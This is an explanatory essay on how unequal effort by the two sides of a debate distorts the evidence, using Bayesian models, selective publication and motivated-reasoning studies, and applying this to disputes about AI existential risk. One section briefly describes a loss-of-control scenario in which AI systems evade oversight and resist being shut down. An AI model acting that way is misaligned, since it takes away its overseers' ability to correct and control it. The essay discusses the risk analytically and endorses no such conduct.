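# Correcting for unequal argumentative effort when weighing debates about AI risk

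## Why does it matter if one side has argued more?

An effort gap is a difference in how much work two sides of a dispute have put into finding, improving and spreading arguments. Such gaps are common. A drug company studies its own product harder than anyone else does, and campaigners know their issue better than people who are indifferent to it. Effort gaps matter to anyone who forms an opinion by weighing the available arguments, as most people must when judging the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI.

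Weighing each argument carefully does not remove the problem. Even if every argument is sound, the total can mislead, because it includes only what somebody looked for and then chose to present. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to which companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials when they seek approval for a drug. The FDA had seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone on file. Journals published the two in which the drug clearly beat a placebo and none of the five in which it did not. A doctor who carefully read every published trial would have counted two successes out of two.

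### Updating on evidence

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose a sealed box has a 50% chance of holding a diamond, and that 60% of boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp, compared with 30% of empty boxes. Out of 100 boxes with diamonds and 100 empty ones, 90 would carry the stamp, and 60 of those would hold a diamond. Someone who sees a blue stamp should therefore raise their estimate that the box holds a diamond from 50% to about 67%.

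The shortcut for this sum is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, works on odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, which is 67% again. If a second clue is independent of the stamp and also has a ratio of 2, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

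The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions in passing that the rule must be applied to all the evidence a person has just received. Someone who hears from a salesman that a stamp is blue has learned both that the stamp is blue and that the salesman chose to mention it.

### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, built a story around that second piece of information. (Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic participants in the AI dispute.) Two boxes are up for auction, and exactly one holds a diamond. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer first writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he fills the space above with signs that favour box B: box B has a blue stamp, box A is shiny, box B is lighter. He leaves out every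 sign that favours box A.

The auction determined the arguer's conclusion before the arguer looked at the signs, so the conclusion is evidence only about which owner bid higher. Yudkowsky allows that this might carry a little information about the diamond, if owners with a good case are more willing to hire an advocate or owners with a bad one are more desperate. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer who lists the signs on both boxes, calculates a probability from them, and only then writes down "85%", so that the number depends on the signs.

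The arguer's conclusion can therefore be set aside, but the blue stamp is still real evidence. In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky supposes that the listener cannot inspect the boxes and that the law forbids the arguer to lie but lets him leave things out. If the listener updates on each true statement he hears, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make him believe anything. Filtered evidence is true evidence that reaches the observer only because someone chose to show it.

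Yudkowsky's way out is to treat the statement as an event with causes of its own, and he illustrates it with a coin. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone throws it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth throws came up heads. How likely is it that the coin leans towards heads? It could be almost anything, Yudkowsky answers, depending on how the speaker picked those throws. Three possible rules give very different figures:

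| How the speaker picks what to report | Likelihood ratio for "leans heads" | Probability that the coin leans heads |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on throws 4, 6 and 9 in advance and reports them whatever they are | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever at least three came up | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reports every head | 1/16 | 6% |

The words and the facts are the same in each row. Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven throws were tails, which is strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

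The clever arguer follows something like that last rule. Suppose there are ten signs, each of which points to box B two times in three if the diamond is in B and one time in three if it is not. The arguer recites five that point to B. A listener who multiplies five likelihood ratios of 2 gets odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. But the arguer is paid to recite every favourable sign, so stopping at five reveals that the other five point to box A, and the right answer is 50%.

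Yudkowsky explained in the comments under the sequel that the listener's probability should rise while the arguer talks, since each new point rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more to say, and then fall sharply when the arguer says "Therefore". With these numbers, a listener who has heard five points and does not yet know whether a sixth is coming should be at about 81%. If the arguer stops there, the listener should drop to 50%.

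Correcting for one side's extra effort weakens its case, but the remaining evidence can still be strong. If the arguer finds seven signs out of ten for box B, the odds are still 16 to 1 in its favor. Yudkowsky warns in both essays against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes.

*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives the general condition under which a listener may treat "someone told me this" as "this is true". The speaker must have been equally likely to say it in every situation in which it is true. The paper illustrates this with an old puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, knowing that the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can. If the jailer says "*c*", *b* must be the one who lives, because otherwise the jailer would have named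 *b*. So *a* learns from a true remark about *c* that he himself will die. Grünwald and Halpern show that their condition holds rather rarely. An advocate routinely violates it, since he mentions the stamp only because it helps his case.

In the toy case, the listener knows the arguer's rule and that there were ten signs. In a real dispute he knows neither, so he must also work out how large the correction should be, which the next section discusses.

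### Where an effort gap enters

An effort gap can distort our view of a debate when people look for arguments, when they pass them on, and when listeners decide whether to stay.

A side that searches more finds more arguments, even if it distorts none of them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes an example from the tobacco industry's long campaign against the evidence on smoking. The industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the US National Cancer Institute who studied asbestos. Hueper's work was good, and he was right that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was useful to cigarette makers because it gave them another cause to point to. To get this evidence, they only had to find a scientist whose honest research suited them and help him do more of it.

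Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model of how scientific results reach policy makers. Simulated scientists compare two treatments, one that works half the time and a newer one that works slightly more often, and share their results with one another. Simulated policy makers run no trials. They start out doubtful about the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and forwards to the policy makers only those that happen, by chance, to favour the old treatment. Nobody in the model fakes or hides a study. Even so, under a wide range of settings, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that the old one was.

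The simulated policy makers behind that result take everything at face value, like the listener who multiplies five ratios of 2, and they may count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. The model shows how badly such a listener can do, but we can learn little from it about one who allows for the filter. Even the naive policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists. The distortion was worst when the question was hard and each study was small, because chance then produces many real results that point the wrong way.

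The distortion can be milder in cases where it has been measured. For the four newer antidepressants that Turner and colleagues examined, the average advantage over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files, a difference of 0.05. For twelve older drugs the difference was 0.10. Some of this inflation came from articles that presented failed trials as successes, which goes beyond filtering. A reader of the journals would have correctly concluded that the drugs beat placebo on average, but would have overestimated by how much.

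The audience is the least visible of the three. People who find the opening of an argument weak tend to leave, and seldom write down why. Those who stay learn the details, answer the easy objections and become the people outsiders consult. An observer who consults the best-informed people may therefore be hearing mostly from those who found the opening plausible, even if the arguments on both sides were equally easy to find.

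None of this requires anyone to lie. The tobacco companies were acting in bad faith, but Hueper was not, and neither were the scientists in the model. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair and reports one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and the balanced reporting did not help them in any setting. Sincere belief can also create an effort gap, because someone who thinks a danger is real has a reason to spend years on it, while someone who thinks it imaginary usually works on something else. Pointing out an effort gap therefore describes how the arguments came to be made, without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

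### The dispute over AI existential risk

AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Much of the dispute is about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that experts' views on how likely such scenarios are "vary widely".

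Here, "the concerned" are people who give AI existential risk a high probability, and "the sceptical" are people who give it a low one. Each label covers a range of views. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. It also reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss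 of control in the very near term.

A sceptic in this sense can still worry about AI. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Support for a slowdown is also not enough to classify someone as concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but a person could favour this and still think extinction very unlikely.

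Turner and colleagues could measure how selectively antidepressant trials were published because the FDA held the complete record. Nobody keeps a similar record of arguments about AI, including the objections that someone tried and dropped and the readers who left unconvinced. It is not even obvious which side has argued more, since that depends on where one looks, as a later section shows.

The same difficulty comes up on a smaller scale when a developer decides whether to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually writes it about its own product, so the company making the argument also has a stake in its conclusion.

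## What is an argument worth when it is the best of many attempts?

Yudkowsky's clever arguer recites every sign that favours box B, so a listener who knows the total number of signs can count the ones he left out. Most advocates have less room. A newspaper column has space for one main argument, so a careful columnist tries several and keeps the strongest. Showing only the strongest of n attempted arguments is called best-of-n selection, and the reader sees no trace of the others.

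In a small model, we can calculate exactly how far an argument should move a reader who knows it was selected as the best of n attempts. The answer depends heavily on n.

### The value of a best argument

Suppose a fair judge could measure the strength of each attempt to argue for a claim. Strengths follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, so about two-thirds of attempts land within 1 of the average. The average is +0.5 if the claim is true and −0.5 if it is false, since good arguments are easier to find for true claims. Even so, about 7% of attempts to argue for a false claim reach +1 or more by luck.

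Take first an argument that its author found on a single attempt, with strength m. Its likelihood ratio is the height of the "true" curve at m divided by the height of the "false" curve:

e^(−(m − 0.5)²/2) ÷ e^(−(m + 0.5)²/2) = e^m

Here e is about 2.718. An argument of strength 0 is neutral, one of strength 1 favours the claim 2.7 to 1, and one of strength 2.5 favours it 12 to 1.

Now suppose the author made n attempts and showed only the best. For the best to have strength m, one attempt must land at m and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1 falls below x. Each of the other attempts falls below m with probability Φ(m − 0.5) if the claim is true and Φ(m + 0.5) if it is false. The likelihood ratio becomes:

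e^m × [Φ(m − 0.5) / Φ(m + 0.5)]^(n − 1)

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) derives the same expression for a wide family of curves. It studies a game in which a biased researcher reports the most favourable of several results and an evaluator decides whether to accept.

The bracket is always below 1 because an attempt to argue for a claim is more likely to beat m if the claim is true. Each attempt that fails to beat m is therefore weak evidence against the claim. At m = 2.5 the bracket is 0.977 divided by 0.999, or about 0.979, so each failed attempt lowers the likelihood ratio by about 2%. Nine failed attempts hardly matter, but 99 lower the ratio by 88%.

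| Attempts (n) | Average best if the claim is true | Average best if it is false | Likelihood ratio of a best argument of 2.5 | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 12 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.04 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.01 | 2.01 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 3.74 | 2.74 | about 1 in 200 million | almost 0 |

The middle columns show why. After 100 attempts, a best argument of 2.5 lies halfway between what a true claim usually yields and what a false one does, so it hardly favours either. After 1,000 attempts, 2.5 is lower than even a false claim usually yields, and the chance that a true claim would yield nothing above 2.5 is about 1 in 10 billion.

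No sensible reader should end up at 200 million to 1 because of a newspaper column. That figure depends on the 1,000 attempts being independent, which real arguments never are. It does not follow from the more realistic assumption discussed below.

### Adding an opponent

Suppose opponents' attempts to argue against the claim average +0.5 if the claim is false and −0.5 if it is true, the reverse of supporters' attempts. Supporters made 100 attempts with a best of 2.5, and opponents made 10 with a best of 2.0.

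A reader who takes both arguments at face value weighs 12 to 1 for the claim against 7.4 to 1 for the other side, and ends up favouring the claim by 1.65 to 1. After correction, the supporters' argument is worth only 1.4 to 1. The opponents' argument is still worth 4.2 to 1, a smaller reduction, because they had only nine failed attempts. Together, the corrected arguments give odds of about 2.9 to 1 against the claim. A reader who started at 50% should end up at 25%, compared with 62% without the correction.

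If the supporters had also made just 10 attempts, the same two arguments would favour the claim by 2.4 to 1, so the effort gap alone reverses the verdict. When both sides make the same number of attempts, searching strengthens their best arguments equally, and the correct side stays ahead by 1 on average. That lead almost disappears when the wrong side makes 100 attempts and the correct side makes 10. Their best arguments then average 2.01 and 2.04, and a reader who backs the better one is right only about half the time. If the wrong side makes 1,000 attempts against 10, it usually has the better argument.

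In this model, the gap gets harder to widen as the number of attempts grows. The average best of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from a bell curve centred on zero is about 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 0.97, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73 for ten times as much additional work. For a reader who makes no correction, the first step inflates the odds by a factor of about 2.6 and the second by about 2.1. A side with ten times the budget gets a better best argument, but much less than ten times better. The neglected side therefore gains the most from its first few serious attempts.

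### When a good argument counts against its own claim

In this model, an argument that would support a claim on its own can lower the claim's probability once the reader learns how many attempts it was chosen from. This happens after a little over 30 attempts for an argument of strength 2.0, about 115 for one of strength 2.5, and about 500 for one of strength 3.0. The argument itself is no weaker, but the failure of so many attempts to find a better one counts against the claim.

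People sometimes reason this way without any formula. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) devised a game called the Stick Contest in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. A judge must decide whether five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. The judge cannot see the sticks, but two contestants can, and each may reveal one. One contestant is rewarded if the judge decides "longer", and the other if the judge decides "shorter".

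Suppose the first contestant reveals a six-inch stick. A contestant who wanted the verdict "longer" would have shown the longest stick available, so the other four are probably six inches or less. The average of all five is then more likely to be around four, even though a six-inch stick taken at face value favours "longer" because it exceeds five.

Before playing the judge, the 723 participants said which stick they thought each contestant would show first. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. For this group a weak stick backfired, with an average answer of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The remaining third gave an average answer of 50.1, so the weak stick had almost no effect on them as a group. As the model implies, the effect of weak evidence depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. A listener who thinks the speaker picked an argument at random has no reason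 to infer from its weakness that the ones left out are weak too.

Listeners can also grow suspicious when they hear too many reasons. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues found that when a speaker defended an action that seemed to need no defence, participants inferred that the speaker had expected disagreement. The reasons also seemed to persuade less as a result, although Pulapura and colleagues want more experiments before concluding this. This effect is separate from best-of-n selection because the listener learns about the controversy, and only indirectly about the claim.

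A weak best argument counts against a claim only if the claim's being true would make strong arguments easier to find. The model includes this assumption by setting the two averages 1 apart. If they were equal, the likelihood ratio would be 1 regardless of the best argument's strength or the length of the search. Some claims are close to that case, such as a claim that a particular fisherman ate bread on a particular day in the year 900. Nobody can find good evidence about what he ate, so the lack of it is no reason to doubt the claim. Similarly, if a loss of control over AI would leave few traces until shortly before it happened, the absence of strong direct evidence today should count less against existential risk than it would if we expected the danger to build up visibly.

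### The no alternatives argument

A failed search for alternatives can also support a claim. Scientists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test because years of effort have produced no rival that fits the known facts. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set out when this is reasonable. Their example is the Higgs mechanism in particle physics. From the 1980s, physicists strongly believed that no alternative to it could account for the data, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find signs of it.

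Their proof has two steps. First, if few rival theories are possible, scientists who search are less likely to find one, so a failed search makes it more probable that there are few. Second, if there are few, the existing theory is more likely to be right, because there were fewer wrong ones for scientists to find first. "Right" here means that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. The proof also assumes that the search result affects the theory's probability only through the number of rivals, and that the difficulty of the problem is unrelated to that number. Under these conditions, failure to find a rival must raise the theory's probability, even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

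The proof leaves open how much the probability rises. Scientists may have found no rival because there is none, or because the problem is too hard for them. A made-up example shows how the two explanations compete:

- There is a 50% chance that a theory has no rivals, in which case it is right with probability 90%. If it has rivals, it is right with probability 30%. Its overall probability is therefore 60%.
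- There is a 50% chance that the problem is hard. If rivals exist, scientists find one 90% of the time when the problem is easy and 10% of the time when it is hard.

Suppose they search and find nothing. The probability that the theory is right rises from 60% to 70%, but the probability that the problem is hard rises proportionally more, from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and that it weakens the argument. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) similarly argues that an observer who thought from the start that scientists might lack diligence or cleverness will mostly conclude that they did.

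A track record can help separate the two explanations. If earlier theories in the same field also had no known rivals and most later passed their tests, scientists in that field are probably not just missing the alternatives. Critics doubt that this is enough. The philosopher Tushar Menon has argued that the no alternatives argument matters only for someone whose starting beliefs about the number of rivals are implausibly well tuned. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required beliefs are reasonable in a successful research field. Even if that reply is right, the argument is weaker in a field without a record of tested predictions, and forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no such record.

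The same reasoning applies when someone defends a claim by saying that nobody has found a good objection. Whether this supports the claim depends on how hard people looked. In the model with two sides, suppose the opponents' best argument has a strength of only 1.0. If it was their only attempt, it still counts 2.7 to 1 against the claim. If it was the best of 10 attempts, it counts about 5.5 to 1 in the claim's favour. Someone who points to the weakness of the other side's case therefore needs to show that the other side really tried.

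### When the length of the search is hidden

So far we have assumed that the reader knows n. Usually the reader doesn't, and averaging the likelihood ratios for the possible values of n is misleading. Suppose the 2.5 argument was the best of either 10 or 100 attempts, with equal probability. The likelihood ratios are 10 and 1.4, which average 5.7, but the correct ratio is only about 2.3.

The reason is that the argument's strength is evidence about n, the number of attempts. If the claim is false, a best argument of about 2.5 is nearly nine times as likely to come from 100 attempts as from 10. If the claim is true, it is only slightly more likely to come from 100. So when such an argument misleads the reader, it probably came from the longer search, and those cases should weigh heavily. An early draft of the work by Di Tillio and colleagues reaches a similar, more general conclusion that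 uncertainty about the extent of selection tends to hurt the evaluator.

Selective disclosure also hurts honest advocates. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies a sender who can omit observations from a data set but cannot invent any, and a receiver who does not know how much data the sender started with. A sender with plenty of data and bad news can delete unfavourable observations until the rest looks exactly like the complete data set of a smaller sender with good news. The receiver cannot tell the two apart, so she gives both the same partial credence. The larger sender gains credibility, and the smaller one loses credibility despite having disclosed everything. The scope for such imitation grows with the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data, and the problem disappears as that uncertainty does. In a debate, a small group with a sound case can lose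 credibility because a large group might have produced an equally good case by searching longer.

In *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky 2025, in progress), the sender chooses how long to search. Each draw costs him the same amount, he shows the receiver only the highest, and she never learns how many he took. Since she knows he has a reason to keep drawing, she assumes that he did, and he must search a great deal just to meet her expectations. Even when each draw costs very little, his total cost is significant, though it would be small if she could see the number of draws.

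The sender gains nothing on average from this search. A receiver who updates correctly will sometimes end up more convinced and sometimes less, but her beliefs must average out to where they started. She does learn something from what she sees, so the effort benefits her but not him. This result relies on a receiver who corrects perfectly. If readers take arguments at face value, the sender gains by searching longer.

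In Lauermann and Wolinsky's model, selection can make the displayed result more or less informative, depending on whether a sender searches harder when he knows the truth is on his side or when he knows it is not. Suppose advocates stop after 10 attempts when they know the claim is true and make 100 when they know it is false. The argument of strength 2.5 is then worth only 1.1 to 1, because the extra search almost exactly makes up for the weaker case. If they instead make 100 attempts when they know the claim is true and 10 when they know it is false, the argument is worth nearly 13 to 1.

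Lauermann and Wolinsky find that either pattern can arise. When even the most impressive results are not much more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, a sender with a bad case can imitate one with a good case fairly easily, so he searches harder and the receiver learns less. For the AI dispute, it would be useful to know whether people search harder when they privately suspect they are wrong. A later section tries to estimate the size of the effort gap, but that size would not show whether they do.

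### What the model leaves out

The assumption of independent attempts is the least realistic one. A hundred essays for a claim may rest on the same two or three premises, and if those premises are poor, all hundred essays suffer. Suppose half the variance in strength is common to every attempt on one side and only the other half is particular to each. The likelihood ratio of a best argument of 2.5 then changes as follows:

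| Attempts | Independent attempts | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 200 million | 1.5 |

Search still lowers the value of the argument, but the best of 1,000 attempts is now slight evidence for its conclusion instead of strong evidence against it. An observer who counts essays, papers or speeches and uses that number in the formula for independent attempts will overcorrect, possibly by an enormous factor. The right number is closer to the number of separate ideas that someone tried, which nobody counts.

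The shape of the curve also matters. With a bell curve, a reader who knows n judges better when the author searches longer. The average best argument for a true claim stays 1 point above the average best for a false one, while the standard deviation of the best argument falls from 1 for a single attempt to about 0.59 for 10, 0.43 for 100 and 0.35 for 1,000. A reader who starts at even odds and corrects perfectly would be wrong 31% of the time after one attempt, 19% after 10, 11% after 100 and 7% after 1,000. A reader who treats the best of 100 as if it were the only attempt would accept practically every claim, true or false.

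Di Tillio and colleagues proved that this benefit depends on the tail of the curve, which describes how often extremely strong results turn up. Their work covers exams in which candidates choose their question, such as those for some French teaching posts, where applicants draw two topics and present the one they prefer. The examiner knows that n is 2, so she can allow for the choice when judging ability. More selection always helps an evaluator who does this if luck follows a bell curve, but always hurts if luck follows an exponential curve, which has a thicker upper tail.

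A thicker tail changes several of the results above. If the curve has the same variance of 1 but exponential tails on both sides (a Laplace distribution), each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.6 to the best argument, instead of adding less each time. No argument can be worth more than 4.1 to 1, even if it was the only attempt. Long search also no longer helps the careful reader, who errs about 25% of the time after one attempt and about 26% after a very large number. With still thicker tails, a spectacular argument becomes almost as likely for a false claim as for a true one. Nobody has measured which curve fits arguments about AI risk or similar subjects. The choice of curve matters little where people can check an argument completely, as with a mathematical proof, which a later section discusses.

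The model also treats strength as one number that the author and the reader both see. In practice, an author selects for what will persuade, which is partly evidence and partly polish, such as style, confidence and a good example. If evidence and polish vary equally and independently, half of the apparent strength gained by choosing the best draft is polish. A reader who corrected perfectly for the number of drafts could still be fooled if he mistook polish for evidence. The amount of polish in the chosen draft depends on what the author looked for when comparing drafts.

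## How does motive shape the search for arguments, and do listeners allow for it?

An author keeps the draft that best serves his purpose, and that purpose also affects which drafts he writes. Motivated search means looking for reasons to support a conclusion one already wants to reach or earns money by reaching. A lobbyist does this knowingly, but someone who merely hopes a claim is true may do it without noticing and pass on the results in good faith.

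Psychologists call the unknowing kind motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in an influential 1990 review that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but that they cannot believe whatever they like. They want to appear rational, so they need a justification that is logical and rests on some evidence. Motive therefore has to influence their conclusions through the search for reasons. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews later research on how it does so.

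### How motive acts on a search

Motive can affect which question people ask. Someone who dislikes a politician can judge her conduct by how politicians ought to behave, while someone who likes her can judge it by how other politicians do behave. Both comparisons are fair, but they lead to opposite verdicts. In the AI dispute, a person who hopes a new system is safe can ask whether anyone has shown it to be dangerous, while a person who fears it can ask whether anyone has shown it to be safe. When there is little evidence, the answer to both questions is no, so both people can feel that the evidence supports them.

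Motive also affects where people look. On average, they prefer sources that agree with them, and even clinical psychologists do this when diagnosing patients. People also remember information that supports their views slightly better. But both effects vary a lot between studies, and Hutmacher and colleagues point out that they are hard to interpret. People committed to a position also have a reason to study the other side closely, which is to rebut it.

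The clearest evidence concerns how hard people examine the information they find. They tend to accept welcome information quickly and to scrutinize unwelcome information until they find a reason to dismiss it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez called this motivated skepticism in a 1992 paper. It can mislead someone even if all his criticisms are correct. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on a claim and has six studies for it and six against, and two in each group have a serious flaw that only careful reading reveals. He checks only the unwelcome studies, correctly throws out two, and is left with six against four. If he counts each remaining study as 2 to 1 evidence, he ends up at 4 to 1, or 80%. Had he checked all twelve, he would have been left with four on each side and stayed at 50%.

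Stopping a search at a convenient moment does little harm if the searcher reports everything he saw. Suppose he looks at signs one at a time, each of which points to the truth two times in three, and stops as soon as he has seen one more sign for his claim than against it. He will eventually get that lead if the claim is true, but only half the time if it is false. The lead therefore favors the claim by 2 to 1, the same ratio a listener would get by taking his complete notes at face value. The listener goes wrong if the searcher leaves out the signs against his claim or examines them more harshly than the signs for it.

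### Debaters on a random side

It is hard to tell whether arguing for a claim makes people believe it, because people usually argue for what they already believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by studying debating tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debates covered 19 motions, on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union. Debaters learned the motion and their side only fifteen minutes before the debate and could not look anything up.

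Each debater filled in a survey at the start of the tournament, another after the fifteen minutes of preparation, and a third after the hour-long debate. The surveys measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability of statements that would help one side if true, for example that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. More accurate answers gave a better chance of a cash prize.
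- **Confidence in the side.** They estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Their own skill was irrelevant to this.
- **Attitudes.** They divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

At the start of the tournament, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on which side had the better case, with each group favoring its own side. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups' charity donations did not clearly differ until after the debate, and the difference then was small.

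Hearing the other side did not close the gaps. After the debate they were 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 on confidence, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters had listened, since those in the online tournaments could name 25% more arguments for the opposing side than before. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked the online debaters about the facts again at the end of the qualifying rounds, most of the effect remained, even though they had debated at least one other motion in between.

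Experience helped with only one of the measures. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as overconfident about their side. Knowing about the effect is evidently not enough to prevent it either. The tournaments' adjudicators, most of whom had been debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts in the online rounds, where it was actually 7.8.

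Averaged over the three measures, the effect was only 21% of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the earlier effects were larger because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easy to move. A shift of a few points would not explain why one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. But these debaters had a quarter of an hour to prepare, had not chosen their side, and were competing for a prize unrelated to the subject. Nobody has run the same experiment on people who argue one side for years and depend on it for their income and friendships.

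Part of the shift came from the arguments the debaters had gathered. They had worked harder to find arguments for their own side, and they did not fully allow for this when they judged which side was stronger. They made the same mistake with their own list of arguments that a listener makes when he takes a clever arguer's list at face value. An advocate's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that he searched fairly for arguments.

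### Can a search mislead someone who wants nothing?

*Rational Polarization*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, explains how searching can shift beliefs in one direction even when the searcher, unlike a debater, has no desire to win. Dorst asks the reader to imagine a few letters with gaps between them and to decide whether any English word fits. If you find a word, you know the answer for certain. If you find none, you may have missed one, so Dorst thinks you should stay close to your starting point of 50%. Because finding a word raises your confidence much more than failing to find one lowers it, searching makes you more confident, on average, that there is a word.

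As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 such puzzles, each with a 50% chance of having a solution, and you find half of the solutions that exist. You will solve about 25. If you lower your confidence in each of the other 75 to 45%, your average confidence over all 100 rises to about 59%, and you should now be 97% sure that more than half of them have solutions. You could have predicted this rise before you started. Yet searching improves your expected accuracy on each puzzle, lowering your average squared error from 0.25 to 0.18. Dorst proves the general result that a person can rightly expect each step in a series to make her more accurate, even when the series as a whole predictably moves her opinion far in one direction.

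The argument depends on whether it is reasonable to stay as high as 45% on an unsolved puzzle. Someone who knew that she finds exactly half of the solutions should drop to 33% on each one. Her average across all the puzzles would then stay at 50%, and she would put the chance that more than half have solutions at about 45%. Dorst's account applies to people who are reasonably unsure how much their failure to find something means. With word puzzles, they can easily resolve that uncertainty by checking the answers and keeping score. Resolving it is much harder for someone who has looked for a flaw in an argument about AI and found none.

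Dorst reports an experiment that supports the claim that such searches polarise people, and uses simulations to extend the account to real disagreements. People who doubt a conclusion look for flaws in the arguments for it and are better at spotting them, so they collect clear evidence on one side and ambiguous evidence on the other. This would produce the pattern Ditto and Lopez described even in people who don't want a particular answer. It could also explain some of what happened at the debating tournaments, where debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments for one side, and each good one they found was clear evidence for that side.

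Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, defend the related habit of rating arguments for one's own view more highly. In one version of their model, a person who is 80% sure of a claim treats a 2 to 1 argument for it as 3 to 1, and a 2 to 1 argument against it as only 1.3 to 1. They show that this can be correct if, while considering the argument, she also learns how well the claim fits her other beliefs. But in this version of the model, someone who starts at 50% and hears two equally strong arguments on opposite sides ends at 55% if the supporting argument came first and at 46% if it came second. A side that reaches new audiences earlier would therefore gain a lasting advantage from the order alone.

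### Telling motive apart from prior belief

People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so a biased judgement could come from the desire or from the belief. Hutmacher and colleagues treat telling the two apart as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. For example, an observer who sees only that a sceptic about AI risk has dismissed a worrying experiment cannot tell whether the sceptic is protecting his self-image or reasoning soundly from a long record of false alarms.

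A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes on how people judge evidence. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy. Only some of them knew the study's results, so the ratings from the others served as a baseline. Both beliefs and wishes biased the ratings. The separation is imperfect, since people may believe that a policy works because they support it, or the reverse. To check whether they are being fair to an experiment on AI behaviour, readers can likewise judge its methods before looking at its results.

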